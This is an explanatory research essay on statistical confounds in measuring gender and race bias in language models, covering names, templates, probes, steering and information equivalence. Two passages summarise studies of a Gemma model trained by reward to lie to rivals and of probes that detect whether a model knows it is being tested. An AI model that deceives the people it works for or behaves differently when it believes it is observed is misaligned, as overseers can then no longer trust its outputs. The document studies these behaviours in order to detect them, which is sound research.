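Bhetwal and colleagues matched their pairs on gender or decade and used regression to adjust for race and popularity. A tester can also, for example, match names on fame beforehand, or use unmatched names and include fame as a covariate, an extra variable that the regression adjusts for. With regression, the tester can keep every name but has to assume a shape for the effect of fame, usually a straight line.

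Here is an invented case in which that assumption fails. The model gives 0.4 to anyone whose fame is at least 2 and nothing to anyone else, and ignores gender:

| | Fame 1 | Fame 2 | Fame 3 | Fame 4 | Fame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | | |
| Men | | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A regression that fits straight lines with the same slope for both genders estimates that each point of fame adds 0.1. The men are 2 points more famous on average, so they should be 0.20 ahead, but they are only 0.13 ahead. The regression therefore estimates a penalty of 0.07 for being a man. Comparing only the man and the woman with a fame of 3 gives the correct answer, zero, but discards four of the six names. The best approach is often to match the names first and then run the regression, which only has to adjust for the small remaining differences, so the shape of the line matters much less.

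### Why an imperfect covariate leaves part of the confound behind

Neither method can fully remove a confound that the tester has measured imprecisely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, so they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, leaves a highly significant correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions using these ratings, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths 92% of the time.

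In the award test, the fame ratings correspond to the heat ratings. Random errors in them flatten the fitted line between fame and score, as they could in Dasgupta and colleagues' regression on familiarity. The regression then subtracts too little for the men's greater fame, and the remainder looks like an effect of gender. The shortfall is the same as with matching, where ratings with a reliability of 0.8 left a fifth of the fame difference. Suppose again that the men are 2 points more famous on average, that each point adds 0.1 to the score, and that gender has no effect. The raw gap in scores is 0.20. The regression removes 0.16 and attributes the remaining 0.04 to gender.

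As with any confound, more names make this error more convincing. Suppose the standard deviation within each gender is 1.5 for the fame ratings and 0.5 for the names' peculiarities. With 80 names of each gender, the standard error is about 0.10, and a gap of 0.04 would be too small to notice. With 5,000 names of each gender, the standard error is 0.012, and the tester would report a significant gender effect about nine times out of ten. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with a reliability of 0.8, correlations of 0.3 and 3,000 observations, the false-positive rate is 16% when it should be 5%. With correlations of 0.2 and 30,000 observations, it is 25%.

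A tester who knows the reliability can correct the estimate. In the example, dividing the regression slope of 0.08 by the reliability of 0.8 gives the true slope of 0.1. Multiplying that by the 2-point difference in fame gives 0.20, so fame accounts for the whole raw gap. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which make this kind of correction and also widen the margin of error to allow for it. Both approaches depend on a good estimate of the reliability. A tester who is unsure of it can repeat the calculation with 0.7 and 0.9 to see how much the conclusion changes. Neither approach helps if the tester measured the wrong property, for example by using birth records instead of counts in text.

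### Wording, order and answer format

Templates deserve the same care as names, because small changes in wording can change the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote the templates from earlier bias tests without changing their essential meaning. One tested whether an early language model, RoBERTa, linked positive traits more with men or with women:

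| Template | Positive traits linked more with men |
|---|---|
| [Person] is [trait] | 22% |
| [Person] was [trait] | 67% |
| [Person] can be described as [trait] | 6% |

In a test of sentiment, 13 of the 40 rewritten templates led to a different conclusion from the original about the existence or direction of a gender bias.

The choice of words to fill the template also affects the scores. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) repeatedly scored three models on a random tenth of the occupation words from a test of gender stereotypes about occupations. The models' scores overlapped so much that their ranking often depended on the draw. Changing verbs such as "bought" to "did not buy" cut one model's measured bias from 42 to 13, although the negation has nothing to do with gender.

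Those models are old, but newer ones are still sensitive to prompt wording. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. Across five wordings of the same question, the models changed 17.1% of their answers at least once. Some of this was randomness, since the models changed 6.3% of their answers when given an identical prompt three times, compared with 10.5% across three wordings. Wording therefore had a modest effect, adding about four percentage points, and it hardly changed which models looked most biased overall.

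Changing the task had a larger effect. When Gan and colleagues recast the stereotypes in the styles of four different benchmarks, 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. They also compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model. Putting all 200 statements into one template gave an average error of 10.6 percentage points relative to the score from 360 templates. Drawing 200 random combinations of statement and template reduced the error to 1.9 points, and deliberately covering every type of template gave 1.8. Their templates varied in task, role and tone as well as wording, so varying only the wording would probably reduce the error less.

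Messing found that wording had even less effect in the data on safety ratings, where it accounted for under 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of rating model accounted for 44%. These were ratings of finished answers, mostly clear-cut ones, so the result may not carry over to choices between two equally suitable names. Generally, testers with a limited budget should vary the task and the answer format before adding more paraphrases when they already have many.

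The answer format can reverse a model's judgment. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, give an example in which a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing it. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" from a list of options and strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy was. When allowed to answer freely, it wrote "The boy." The format also sometimes changed which of three models appeared most biased.

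Order effects can be larger than any of these. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested twelve models on 1.6 million decisions, including several models built to return a choice with probabilities in place of text. Swapping two of the options changed between 0% and 73% of the choices, depending on the model. They therefore ran each item in both orders. If $q_0$ is the probability of the stereotypical answer in one order and $q_1$ in the other, the score and the effect of order are

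$$\frac{q_0 + q_1}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_0 - q_1.$$

In one case the two probabilities were 1.00 and 0.005 because the model was choosing by position. The test revealed almost nothing about its stereotypes, but the average of about 0.50 is also what an unbiased model would get. The tester needs both numbers to tell these cases apart. Where the interface gives probabilities, they are also more informative than choices, because a model that always picks the first name may still give a man's name 99% in that position and a woman's 90%.

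Averaging over templates cannot remove an error that they all share. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or to the fact that it was a test. Averaging over twenty templates that all mention gender would not remove this effect. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a similar example with simulated ratings of students' writing. Averaging over four prompts and three models made the ratings very consistent, and they agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Yet they still favoured longer answers, because every model in the simulation was given that preference.

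New templates can also change what the test measures. "Who should get the award?" and "Who deserves the award more?" are reasonable variants of one question. But "Who is more likely to get the award?" calls for a prediction, and a model could fairly answer with a man's name if men usually win. Kishore advises having two experts confirm that the variants are equivalent before collecting data.

### What to report

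Studies of names often give the most prominence to the total number of responses, which is the least informative figure. Readers need the number of distinct names, templates and models, and the number of responses for each combination. They also need to know which of these the analysis treated as samples from a larger population, because that determines whether the conclusion applies to other names or only to those tested.

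Researchers should report the gender gap with a confidence interval that accounts for variation between names and between templates. They should also give the size of both kinds of variation so that others can plan their own tests. If the outcome is a choice, they should report percentages as well as log-odds. They should show the results for each order of the names separately, along with the share of refusals and unreadable answers. For each confound, they should report the remaining difference between the groups, the reliability of the measure, and the gap before and after adjustment. Publishing the average score of every name lets readers check whether a few names produced the result.

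For the award test, with 80 names of each gender, 20 templates and the standard deviations used above, the central result might read: "The model scored men's names 0.12 higher than women's names of similar fame and frequency (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.33). The standard deviation was 0.5 between names, and the gender gap had a standard deviation of 0.3 between templates." Treating the 16,000 responses as independent would have narrowed the interval to 0.09 to 0.15 and made the gender effect appear certain.

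## Do the same controls work for concepts inside a model?

A tester with access to a model's activations can look for gender in them directly, without asking the model to choose anyone. The usual method starts with two sets of sentences, say 100 about men and 100 about women. The tester runs the model on each sentence, records the activations at one layer and averages them within each set. Subtracting the women's average from the men's gives a *concept direction*, a list of numbers that points from the typical sentence about a woman to the typical sentence about a man. To score a new sentence, the tester takes a weighted sum of its activations, using these numbers as the weights. A linear probe also uses a weighted sum, but a program picks the weights that best separate the labelled examples.

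Both methods have only the activations and the labels to go on, so the direction can include anything that differs between the two sets. If gender shifts the activations along a direction $\mathbf g$ and fame shifts them along another direction $\mathbf f$, the difference between the averages is

$$\mathbf d = \Delta_G\,\mathbf g + \Delta_F\,\mathbf f$$

where $\Delta_G$ and $\Delta_F$ are the differences in gender and fame between the sets. This has the same form as the gap in the award test, and adding more sentences again leaves the fame term unchanged. Tokenization can enter in the same way, because single-token names differ from longer ones in some models' middle layers even when gender is the same.

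### A direction that carries two properties

Suppose each person's activations consist of just two numbers. The gender number is 1 for men and −1 for women. The fame number is 3 for famous people and −3 for unknown people, because fame affects the activations more. On the tester's list, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are famous. The men then average 1 for gender and 1.8 for fame, and the women −1 and −1.8, so the direction is (2, 3.6). It gives these scores:

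| | Gender number | Fame number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous man | 1 | 3 | 2 + 10.8 = 12.8 |
| Famous woman | −1 | 3 | −2 + 10.8 = 8.8 |
| Unknown man | 1 | −3 | 2 − 10.8 = −8.8 |
| Unknown woman | −1 | −3 | −2 − 10.8 = −12.8 |

If the tester labels everyone with a positive score a man, 80% of the labels on this list are right, which looks passable for a gender probe. On a crossed set, the same rule is right only half the time, because it labels every famous woman a man and every unknown man a woman. If the tester had computed the direction from a crossed set, fame would have cancelled out, and the resulting direction, (2, 0), would have labeled everyone correctly.

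A trained probe can do better than a difference in averages, because the famous women and unknown men on the list are evidence that the labels do not stand for fame. In this simple example, it would find gender alone. But real activations contain thousands of numbers, and a probe can memorise a few exceptions by using chance patterns in them. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 examples in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. A real and a misleading property agreed in 90% of the examples, and the misleading one had five times the scale. An ordinary probe relied on the misleading property and used noise to fit the exceptions.

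Their remedy, whitening, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. This greatly reduced the problem in the simulation, where both properties were almost free of noise. With so little noise, their formula gives the misleading property about 2% as much weight as the real one. If the noise were as large as the signal, the figure would be 59%. Whitening is an easy precaution, but it does not replace examples that have one property without the other.

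### Truth and plausibility

Much of the work on this problem concerns truth. A signal in a model's activations that distinguishes true statements from false ones could help detect when the model gives an answer that it has enough information to reject. But true statements also tend to be more plausible as text, and a model trained to predict text can be expected to represent plausibility.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, separated the two with simple statements and their negations, along these lines:

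| | Plausible ending | Implausible ending |
|---|---|---|
| True | The city of Paris is in France | The city of Paris is not in Japan |
| False | The city of Paris is not in France | The city of Paris is in Japan |

In Llama-2-70B, the truth of a statement and the probability of its text correlated at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish words. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claims, labelled only by whether its last word was the most likely or the 100th most likely. These plausibility probes did well on the plain Spanish statements but worse than chance on sets where truth and plausibility conflicted. Adding negated city statements to plain ones in the training data produced truth probes that worked better on negated statements about Spanish words.

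This is good evidence that the models represented something about truth beyond plausibility. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that this could still be whether people commonly believe a statement, since all of their statements were uncontroversial. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements carried over well to logical transformations and short question answering, but that they probably capture a mixture of fact and accepted belief. Including true statements that most people reject would help separate the two.

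Other recent work suggests that truth and plausibility are harder to separate than the results from negated statements suggested. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made statements less probable as text by adding typos, changing the word order, negating them or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each version, so poor results could not come simply from using an old probe on new wording. In one Llama model, probes ranked a true statement above a false one in at least 96% of pairs from the simplest dataset. In all four model families, the probes did worse as the wording became less probable. The decline also appeared among questions that the model answered correctly, so ignorance of the facts does not fully explain it.

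The naturalness of the sentences can therefore affect how well a probe can detect a concept, as well as being mistaken for the concept. If the sentences about women sound odder than those about men, a probe may find less information in them for that reason alone. The choice of layer matters too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early layers seem to capture surface features that can confound truth, and that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when the model has to work out an intermediate result.

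Plausibility is one of several possible confounds. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists earlier findings that answer length, cues in the question and passages containing the answer can all mislead probes. It balances its own training labels so that the answer alone gives no clue to the label. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) replaces natural text with an artificial world, where every subject has one correct attribute and random errors are the only falsehoods. Because true examples tended to occur together, a model could predict the next attribute better by tracking whether the last one was true. Models trained in this world also separated true from false along a direction, so such a direction can form without differences in style or topic, though these may still contribute to the directions testers find in ordinary models.

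### Items of a new kind

Testers normally check a probe on examples held back from training. This catches a probe that has memorised its training examples, but the held-back examples usually share the confound. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game that shows how badly this check can fail. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true number and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

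With a rival, the two are opposites. The table gives the share of pairs in which a "truth probe" ranked a case with the number 1 above a case with the number 0, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards. The model is a version of Gemma trained by reward until it lied to every rival:

| Training examples | Score on rivals |
|---|---|
| Allies only | 0.006 |
| Allies and rivals | 1.000 |

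The 1.000 shows that the true number was still there, although the 0.006 alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide it. The successful probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The probe may also have been reading a copy of the number from the prompt. When another Gemma model had to infer the number by comparing two quantities, a probe could read it only from deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying in that version.

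In a Llama model, Jayabahu found two probes that both scored perfectly on held-out allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rivals. Testing only on familiar cases would not have revealed this difference.

A crossed design can provide the missing cases. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied one to probes that are supposed to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train these on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova added conversational text from an evaluation dataset and rewrote user requests as benchmark questions. These are the shares that two probes classified as a test:

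| Training | Benchmark questions | Conversational evaluation text | User requests | Requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual two sets | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had clearly learned the format, but the other probe may not have learned what a test is. All the user requests, both original and rewritten, came from one collection, so this probe could have learned to recognise that collection. It also classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, although they are tests. Balancing the format removed one confound but probably left another, which only items from new sources could reveal.

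### Control tasks

A probe may also score well because it is powerful enough to learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a *control task*. They gave each word a random label, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its *selectivity*:

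| Probe for parts of speech | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could learn random labels nearly as well. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is a poor imitation of the real task. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task, but it always has the same random label in the control.

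More seriously, this kind of control task does not detect when a gender probe relies on fame. The activations contain information about fame, so a probe that uses it can do much better on the real labels than on random ones. Holding out whole names, not just sentences, is a simpler way to prevent memorisation of names, but a probe that relies on fame would pass that check too.

The control task can, however, include a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. Early states work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, so they detected something besides position.

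The same method works for names. The tester shuffles the labels "man" and "woman" among the famous people, and separately among the unknown people. In the two-number example, 80% of the famous people still have the label "man", and a control probe can get 80% right from fame alone. The direction (2, 3.6) also gets 80%, so it does no better than the control. A probe that had found gender would get 100%.

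### Rival concepts

Another check compares the intended concept with others that could produce the same result. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, did this for 24 concepts in 12 pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To make a direction for Paris, they took a model's activations for a few sentences about the city and subtracted its average activations for neutral sentences. They then *steered* the model by adding the direction to its activations while it processed an unrelated prompt.

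A direction that stood for "famous capital city" would raise the probability of words about Paris and words about Tokyo by similar amounts. Wu and colleagues therefore required the Paris direction to favour Paris over Tokyo, the Tokyo direction to do the reverse, and random directions to do neither. In the five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 71% and 100% of the concepts passed this test.

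Passing the test is stronger evidence when the paired concepts are similar. Paris and Tokyo have a lot in common, but the study also paired a piano with a dinosaur, which rules out few other explanations. Einstein and Shakespeare are both famous men, so neither gender nor fame can explain a difference between them, but a direction that represents physics could. Some of the sentences also name the concept, so a direction may represent the word "Paris" more than the idea of the city. Wu and colleagues recommend further tests that leave the name out.

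Wu and colleagues also examined whether larger models are easier to steer, and found that the result depended on how they measured the effect. With a common set of measurement choices, the effect grew steadily with model size, which made steerability look like an ability that emerges in larger models. In that setup, they added the direction at its raw size, which ranged from 12% to 27% of the size of the activations, depending on the model. They also used one layer and strength for all models and measured only the probability of the first token. They then scaled the direction to each model's activations, chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, and compared each target with its rival. With these changes, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Correcting any one of the original choices was enough to remove the significant trend.

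That interval reflects variation between concepts but not between models. From the smallest of the five Qwen3 models to the largest, the average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. A simple regression on these averages gives an interval of about −3.7 to 4.3 for the slope. With only five models, even a large trend could go unnoticed, so Wu and colleagues are right to say only that they detected no trend.

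Rival concepts were a bigger problem in *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), which tested whether models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity match their activations. To build a probe for wellbeing, Martorell and Bianchi told a model to act happy or sad, recorded its activations as it answered neutral questions, and took the difference between the happy and sad activations, adjusted for how much each activation value varied. They held 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. At every turn, they used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model for ratings from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was.

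If a happiness rating reports wellbeing, it should follow the wellbeing probe more closely than the other three. Even at the start of the model's answer, where the link between ratings and probes was strongest, ratings followed the matching probe most closely in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. On average, the link with the matching probe was 0.08 standard deviations weaker than the strongest link with another probe. In one Llama model, the wellbeing rating's link was 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

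Nine out of 32 is close to the eight expected if each probe were equally likely to come first. The ratings were still somewhat specific, because they favoured the right probe more than when the researchers shuffled the probes' names. The test is also demanding, because the right probe has to beat the best of three rivals.

The fault could lie with the ratings or the probes, and Martorell and Bianchi blame the ratings. The probes' readings changed when the models were told to act happy or sad, and steering the models along the probes' directions changed their tone as expected. The four directions were also only moderately similar, and their similarity explained just 3% of the variation in the links between ratings and the wrong probes, so the probes probably didn't all measure a general good mood. But the checks on tone compared opposite ends of a single state, so a wellbeing probe that also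 responded to interest could have passed them.

Without the rival probes, the ratings would have looked better, since 19 of the 32 had a significant positive link with the right probe. A tester with a gender probe can make the same comparison by training probes for fame, frequency and age on the same names. If the model's award choices follow the fame probe more closely than the gender probe, their link with the gender probe is, on its own, weak evidence of a gender association.

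### What interventions add

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Changing the activations tests whether they affect the output, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between a probe and an answer. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, steering along a state's direction moved its rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 cases. The models evidently used something in those directions to produce the ratings, even though the ratings were not specific to the right state.

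In the two-number example, suppose a model's award score rises by 0.1 for each unit of the fame number and does not depend on the gender number. Adding the supposed gender direction, (2, 3.6), raises the fame number by 3.6 and the score by 0.36. A tester who sees the score rise would wrongly conclude that gender affects it. Adding the direction from the crossed set, (2, 0), would leave the score unchanged.

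Deleting the direction (2, 3.6) would mostly damage the model's information about fame. It would remove only 13% of the difference between equally famous men and women, but 51% of the difference between famous and unknown people of the same gender.

Real models behave similarly. When Marks and Tegmark added their plausibility direction to false statements in Llama-2-70B, the model moved 68% of the way towards treating them as true, compared with 81% for a direction from city statements and their negations. The plausibility direction was poor at classifying statements as true or false, but it was effective at changing the model's answers. It probably worked because they tested it on statements about Spanish words, where truth and plausibility almost coincide. In one of Jayabahu's models, the probe that tracked the truth best was also less effective at changing the answers.

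Steering can also affect concepts the tester did not intend to change. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that this happens when their representations are entangled with the target's. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), researchers steered models towards a broad mathematical concept while the models processed texts about a narrower one. Measuring only the broad concept would have suggested that the steering worked. Its score moved more than most, but its median rank among 136 concepts was only between 17th and 48th, depending on the setting.

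A comparison with other directions of equal size can reveal such problems. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered models towards simple tasks and scored the effect. A score of 1 meant that steering had the same effect as a much more thorough replacement of the activations. In Llama, the vector for translating into Spanish scored 0.82, and no comparison direction scored above 0.09. In Qwen, the vector for changing verbs to the past tense scored 0.54, but the vector for a different task scored at least 0.61. The Qwen result is therefore poor evidence that the vector represented the past tense in particular.

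Both vectors were also much larger than the natural change, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. Steering with such large vectors may work by disrupting later layers in a way that never occurs in ordinary use, so steering experiments should include a test at realistic strength.

Shih and colleagues also describe a more convincing intervention. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its position after each one, then edited its internal record of one position without changing the written text. If the edit worked, the model should apply the next move to the new position. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which a general push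 towards one answer could not explain.

Editing along a gender direction should have equally specific effects. After a tester edits the activations for "Daniel Reed" to make him a woman, the model should write "her" where it would have written "his", but give the same answers about Reed's profession, age and prizes. The tester can repeat the edit with famous and unknown names, and check the award choice only if these answers stay the same. If the edit also makes the model treat an unknown person as famous, a change in who gets the award is not evidence about gender.

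## Can race or gender be separated from what names also signal?

Being famous is not part of being a man, so a tester can treat fame as a confound without defining gender. It is harder to decide whether social class is a confound for race, because distinctively Black American names suggest a family's class as well as its race, and some scholars regard class as part of race. Whether a tester should hold class constant therefore depends on what "race" means in the conclusion.

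### Names and class in the résumé experiment

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) usually answered each job advertisement with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they gave one résumé, chosen at random, a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They found the names by searching Massachusetts birth certificates for first names much more common in one group than in the other. They then asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many respondents did not identify as Black.

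Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with white names, or about one in 10, and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names, or about one in 15.

The names also differed in social background. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured this by the share of babies whose mothers had finished high school:

| | Babies with names from the experiment | All babies in the group |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 91.7% | 83.9% |
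| Black women | 61.0% | 70.2% |
| White men | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Black men | 66.7% | 68.9% |

Among women, the names differed by 31 percentage points, more than twice the 14-point difference in the population. Choosing distinctive names had exaggerated the class difference between the groups.

If employers were responding to class, names common among people with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this within each of the four race and gender groups. All four correlations were negative, from −0.03 to −0.60, though none was statistically significant. If employers took a Black name as a sign of poverty, an address in a wealthier neighborhood should have helped Black applicants more. Such an address raised callbacks, but by no more for Black names than for white ones. They concluded that there was little evidence for the class explanation.

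However, the test of mothers' education was weak. Each group had at most nine names with data, so a correlation had to reach about 0.7 to be significant. Each man's name appeared on only about 70 résumés, so its callback rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The experiment also had no Black and white names of similar background to compare directly. The figure for mothers' education was at most about 77% among the Black names (Aisha and Rasheed) and at least 81% among the white names (Carrie).

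*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites work by the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt, among others, as evidence that Black names lead people to form beliefs about socioeconomic status. In Gaddis's survey, the Black names people recognised most reliably were those given by mothers with little education, which makes it harder to choose names that signal race but not class.

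### Information equivalence

The class objection is an instance of a general problem that Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define formally. Let $Z$ be 1 if a person reads one version of a description and 0 if they read the other, and let $B_i$ be person $i$'s beliefs about background features. The two versions are *information equivalent* if

$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) \quad \text{for every person } i.$$

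The change in wording should alter what people believe about the target concept and nothing else that affects their answer. "Background" normally excludes the consequences of the target concept. For example, if democracy makes countries richer, the belief that a democratic country is rich may be part of democracy's effect. This exception matters a lot for race, because people disagree about whether class is a background feature or a consequence of race.

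Readers routinely violate information equivalence by using what they know about the world to fill in missing details. In one experiment, Dafoe and colleagues told Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons and randomly described it as a democracy or not. People who read that it was a democracy were also more likely to think it was rich, mostly white, mostly Christian and an American ally. All ten background beliefs in the study differed depending on the description. Asking participants to think of the country in the abstract did little to reduce these differences. Adding details about its trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about those topics and closely related ones, but not in other beliefs.

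The most effective remedy was a story in which chance determined whether a country stayed democratic. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survives and the country remains a democracy, and in the other the president dies and the army takes over. Because luck determines the outcome, readers have less reason to imagine that the two countries differ in religion or wealth. Dafoe and colleagues found it hard to think of a similar story in which chance assigns someone's race.

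Researchers examined a study of welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. Adding an assessment of each applicant's quality as a worker made participants' beliefs about work history and criminal convictions more similar across names. But their beliefs about whether the applicant grew up poor and whether she would soon have another child still differed by name.

Adding details can introduce new differences. In the résumé experiment, a stronger résumé raised callbacks by 27% for white names and by a statistically insignificant 8% for Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered the possible explanation that employers discount some of a Black applicant's achievements because they think affirmative action made them easier to obtain, though they doubted this for skills that are easy to verify. If employers do this, the same line on two résumés would lead them to different beliefs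 about the two applicants.

A tester can check information equivalence in a language model by asking it to estimate the class, age, religion and citizenship of each invented applicant. The model should see the whole résumé, since a stated degree or job may override what the name suggests. If the estimates differ between the lists of names, the names signal more than the target concept. Similar estimates are less conclusive, because a model may not state an inference that still affects its decisions.

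### A test on state legislators

Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, measured both what names suggest and how people respond to them. In a survey, Americans judged 12 men's names, with about 65 judgments per name. The averages for the four names in each group were:

| Names | Perceived as the intended group | Perceived as working class | Perceived as immigrants |
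|---|---|---|---|
| White, e.g. Ethan Miller | 90% | 15% | 17% |
| Black, e.g. Jamal Gaines | 86% | 29% | 14% |
| Hispanic, e.g. Joe Garcia | 81% | 29% | 41% |

The names signalled the intended groups well, but they clearly violated information equivalence because they also signalled other traits, such as class. These other signals varied between names within the same group. For example, 20% of respondents thought Tyreke Brown was working class, compared with 45% for Jamal Gaines.

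The researchers then emailed 4,460 American state legislators in the name of a student who wanted help registering to vote. Legislators replied less often when the name suggested a lower class. Landgrave and Weller's fitted line predicts reply rates of 52% for Ethan Miller and 42% for Jamal Gaines.

When Landgrave and Weller analysed class, ethnicity, gender and migrant status together, the class effect stayed about the same. The disadvantage for Black names, which had been a statistically insignificant 3 points, disappeared. But the disadvantage for Hispanic names grew from 7 points to 14, so class cannot explain all of the discrimination. They conclude that researchers cannot attribute such discrimination to minority status alone.

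The survey is good evidence that the names conveyed several things at once, but the emails are much weaker evidence of how much each one mattered. The combined analysis estimates five effects and a baseline from only 12 names, so one unusually popular or unpopular name could change several of the estimates. Its standard errors also appear to treat every email as independent.

Landgrave and Weller deliberately paired Hispanic surnames with English first names. In their survey, replacing "Joe" with "Jose" raised the share of people who thought the student was not a citizen by 19 percentage points, and non-citizens cannot vote in federal elections. "Joe Garcia" therefore helps separate ethnicity from citizenship. The name may also suggest someone whose family has adopted English names, in which case the test covers a narrower group than Hispanic Americans.

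### The case for holding other traits constant

Suppose a hiring model gives lower scores to everyone whose name suggests a poor family, whether they are Black or white. A tester who compares typical Black names with typical white ones will report racial bias. The tester will overlook the poor white applicants whom the model also marks down, and the company may then choose a remedy that does nothing for them. The tester will also wrongly predict that a Black applicant whose name suggests a wealthy family is at a disadvantage.

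Holding class constant avoids these mistakes. It also matches a common idea of discrimination, in which two people who are alike in every relevant way are treated differently because of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who criticise this approach, quote a typical statement of it from Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, in which researchers add as many controls as they can, hoping to attribute a difference between Black and white defendants to race and not to criminal records or socioeconomic status.

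The same reasoning applies to age and religion. In the résumé experiment, four of the nine Black men's names (Rasheed, Kareem, Hakim and Jamal) are of Arabic origin and may have suggested that the applicant was Muslim. Their callback rates average 5.0%, compared with 6.7% for the other five. Mothers of people with these four names were also better educated. On average, 73% had finished high school, compared with 60% for the other names with data. A penalty for seeming Muslim could therefore have hidden a penalty for seeming poor. The numbers are too small to establish either penalty, but because one effect can hide another, a tester may need to hold several traits constant at once.

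### Race as a bundle of elements

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, describe race as a bundle of elements that researchers can separate, rather than a single, unchangeable characteristic. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, quotes a summary that lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these elements.

On this view, controlling for class can remove part of what the tester set out to measure. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a set of lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), describes the difficulty as everything being "post-treatment". A person has a race from birth, and it can affect where they grow up, which schools they attend and how much they earn. Comparing Black and white people with the same income, school and neighbourhood therefore leaves out any effect race has through those three factors.

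The importance of each element also varies by country. According to the slides, in Haiti skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnic and racial categories do, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala. A list of traits to hold constant in one country may therefore be wrong for another.

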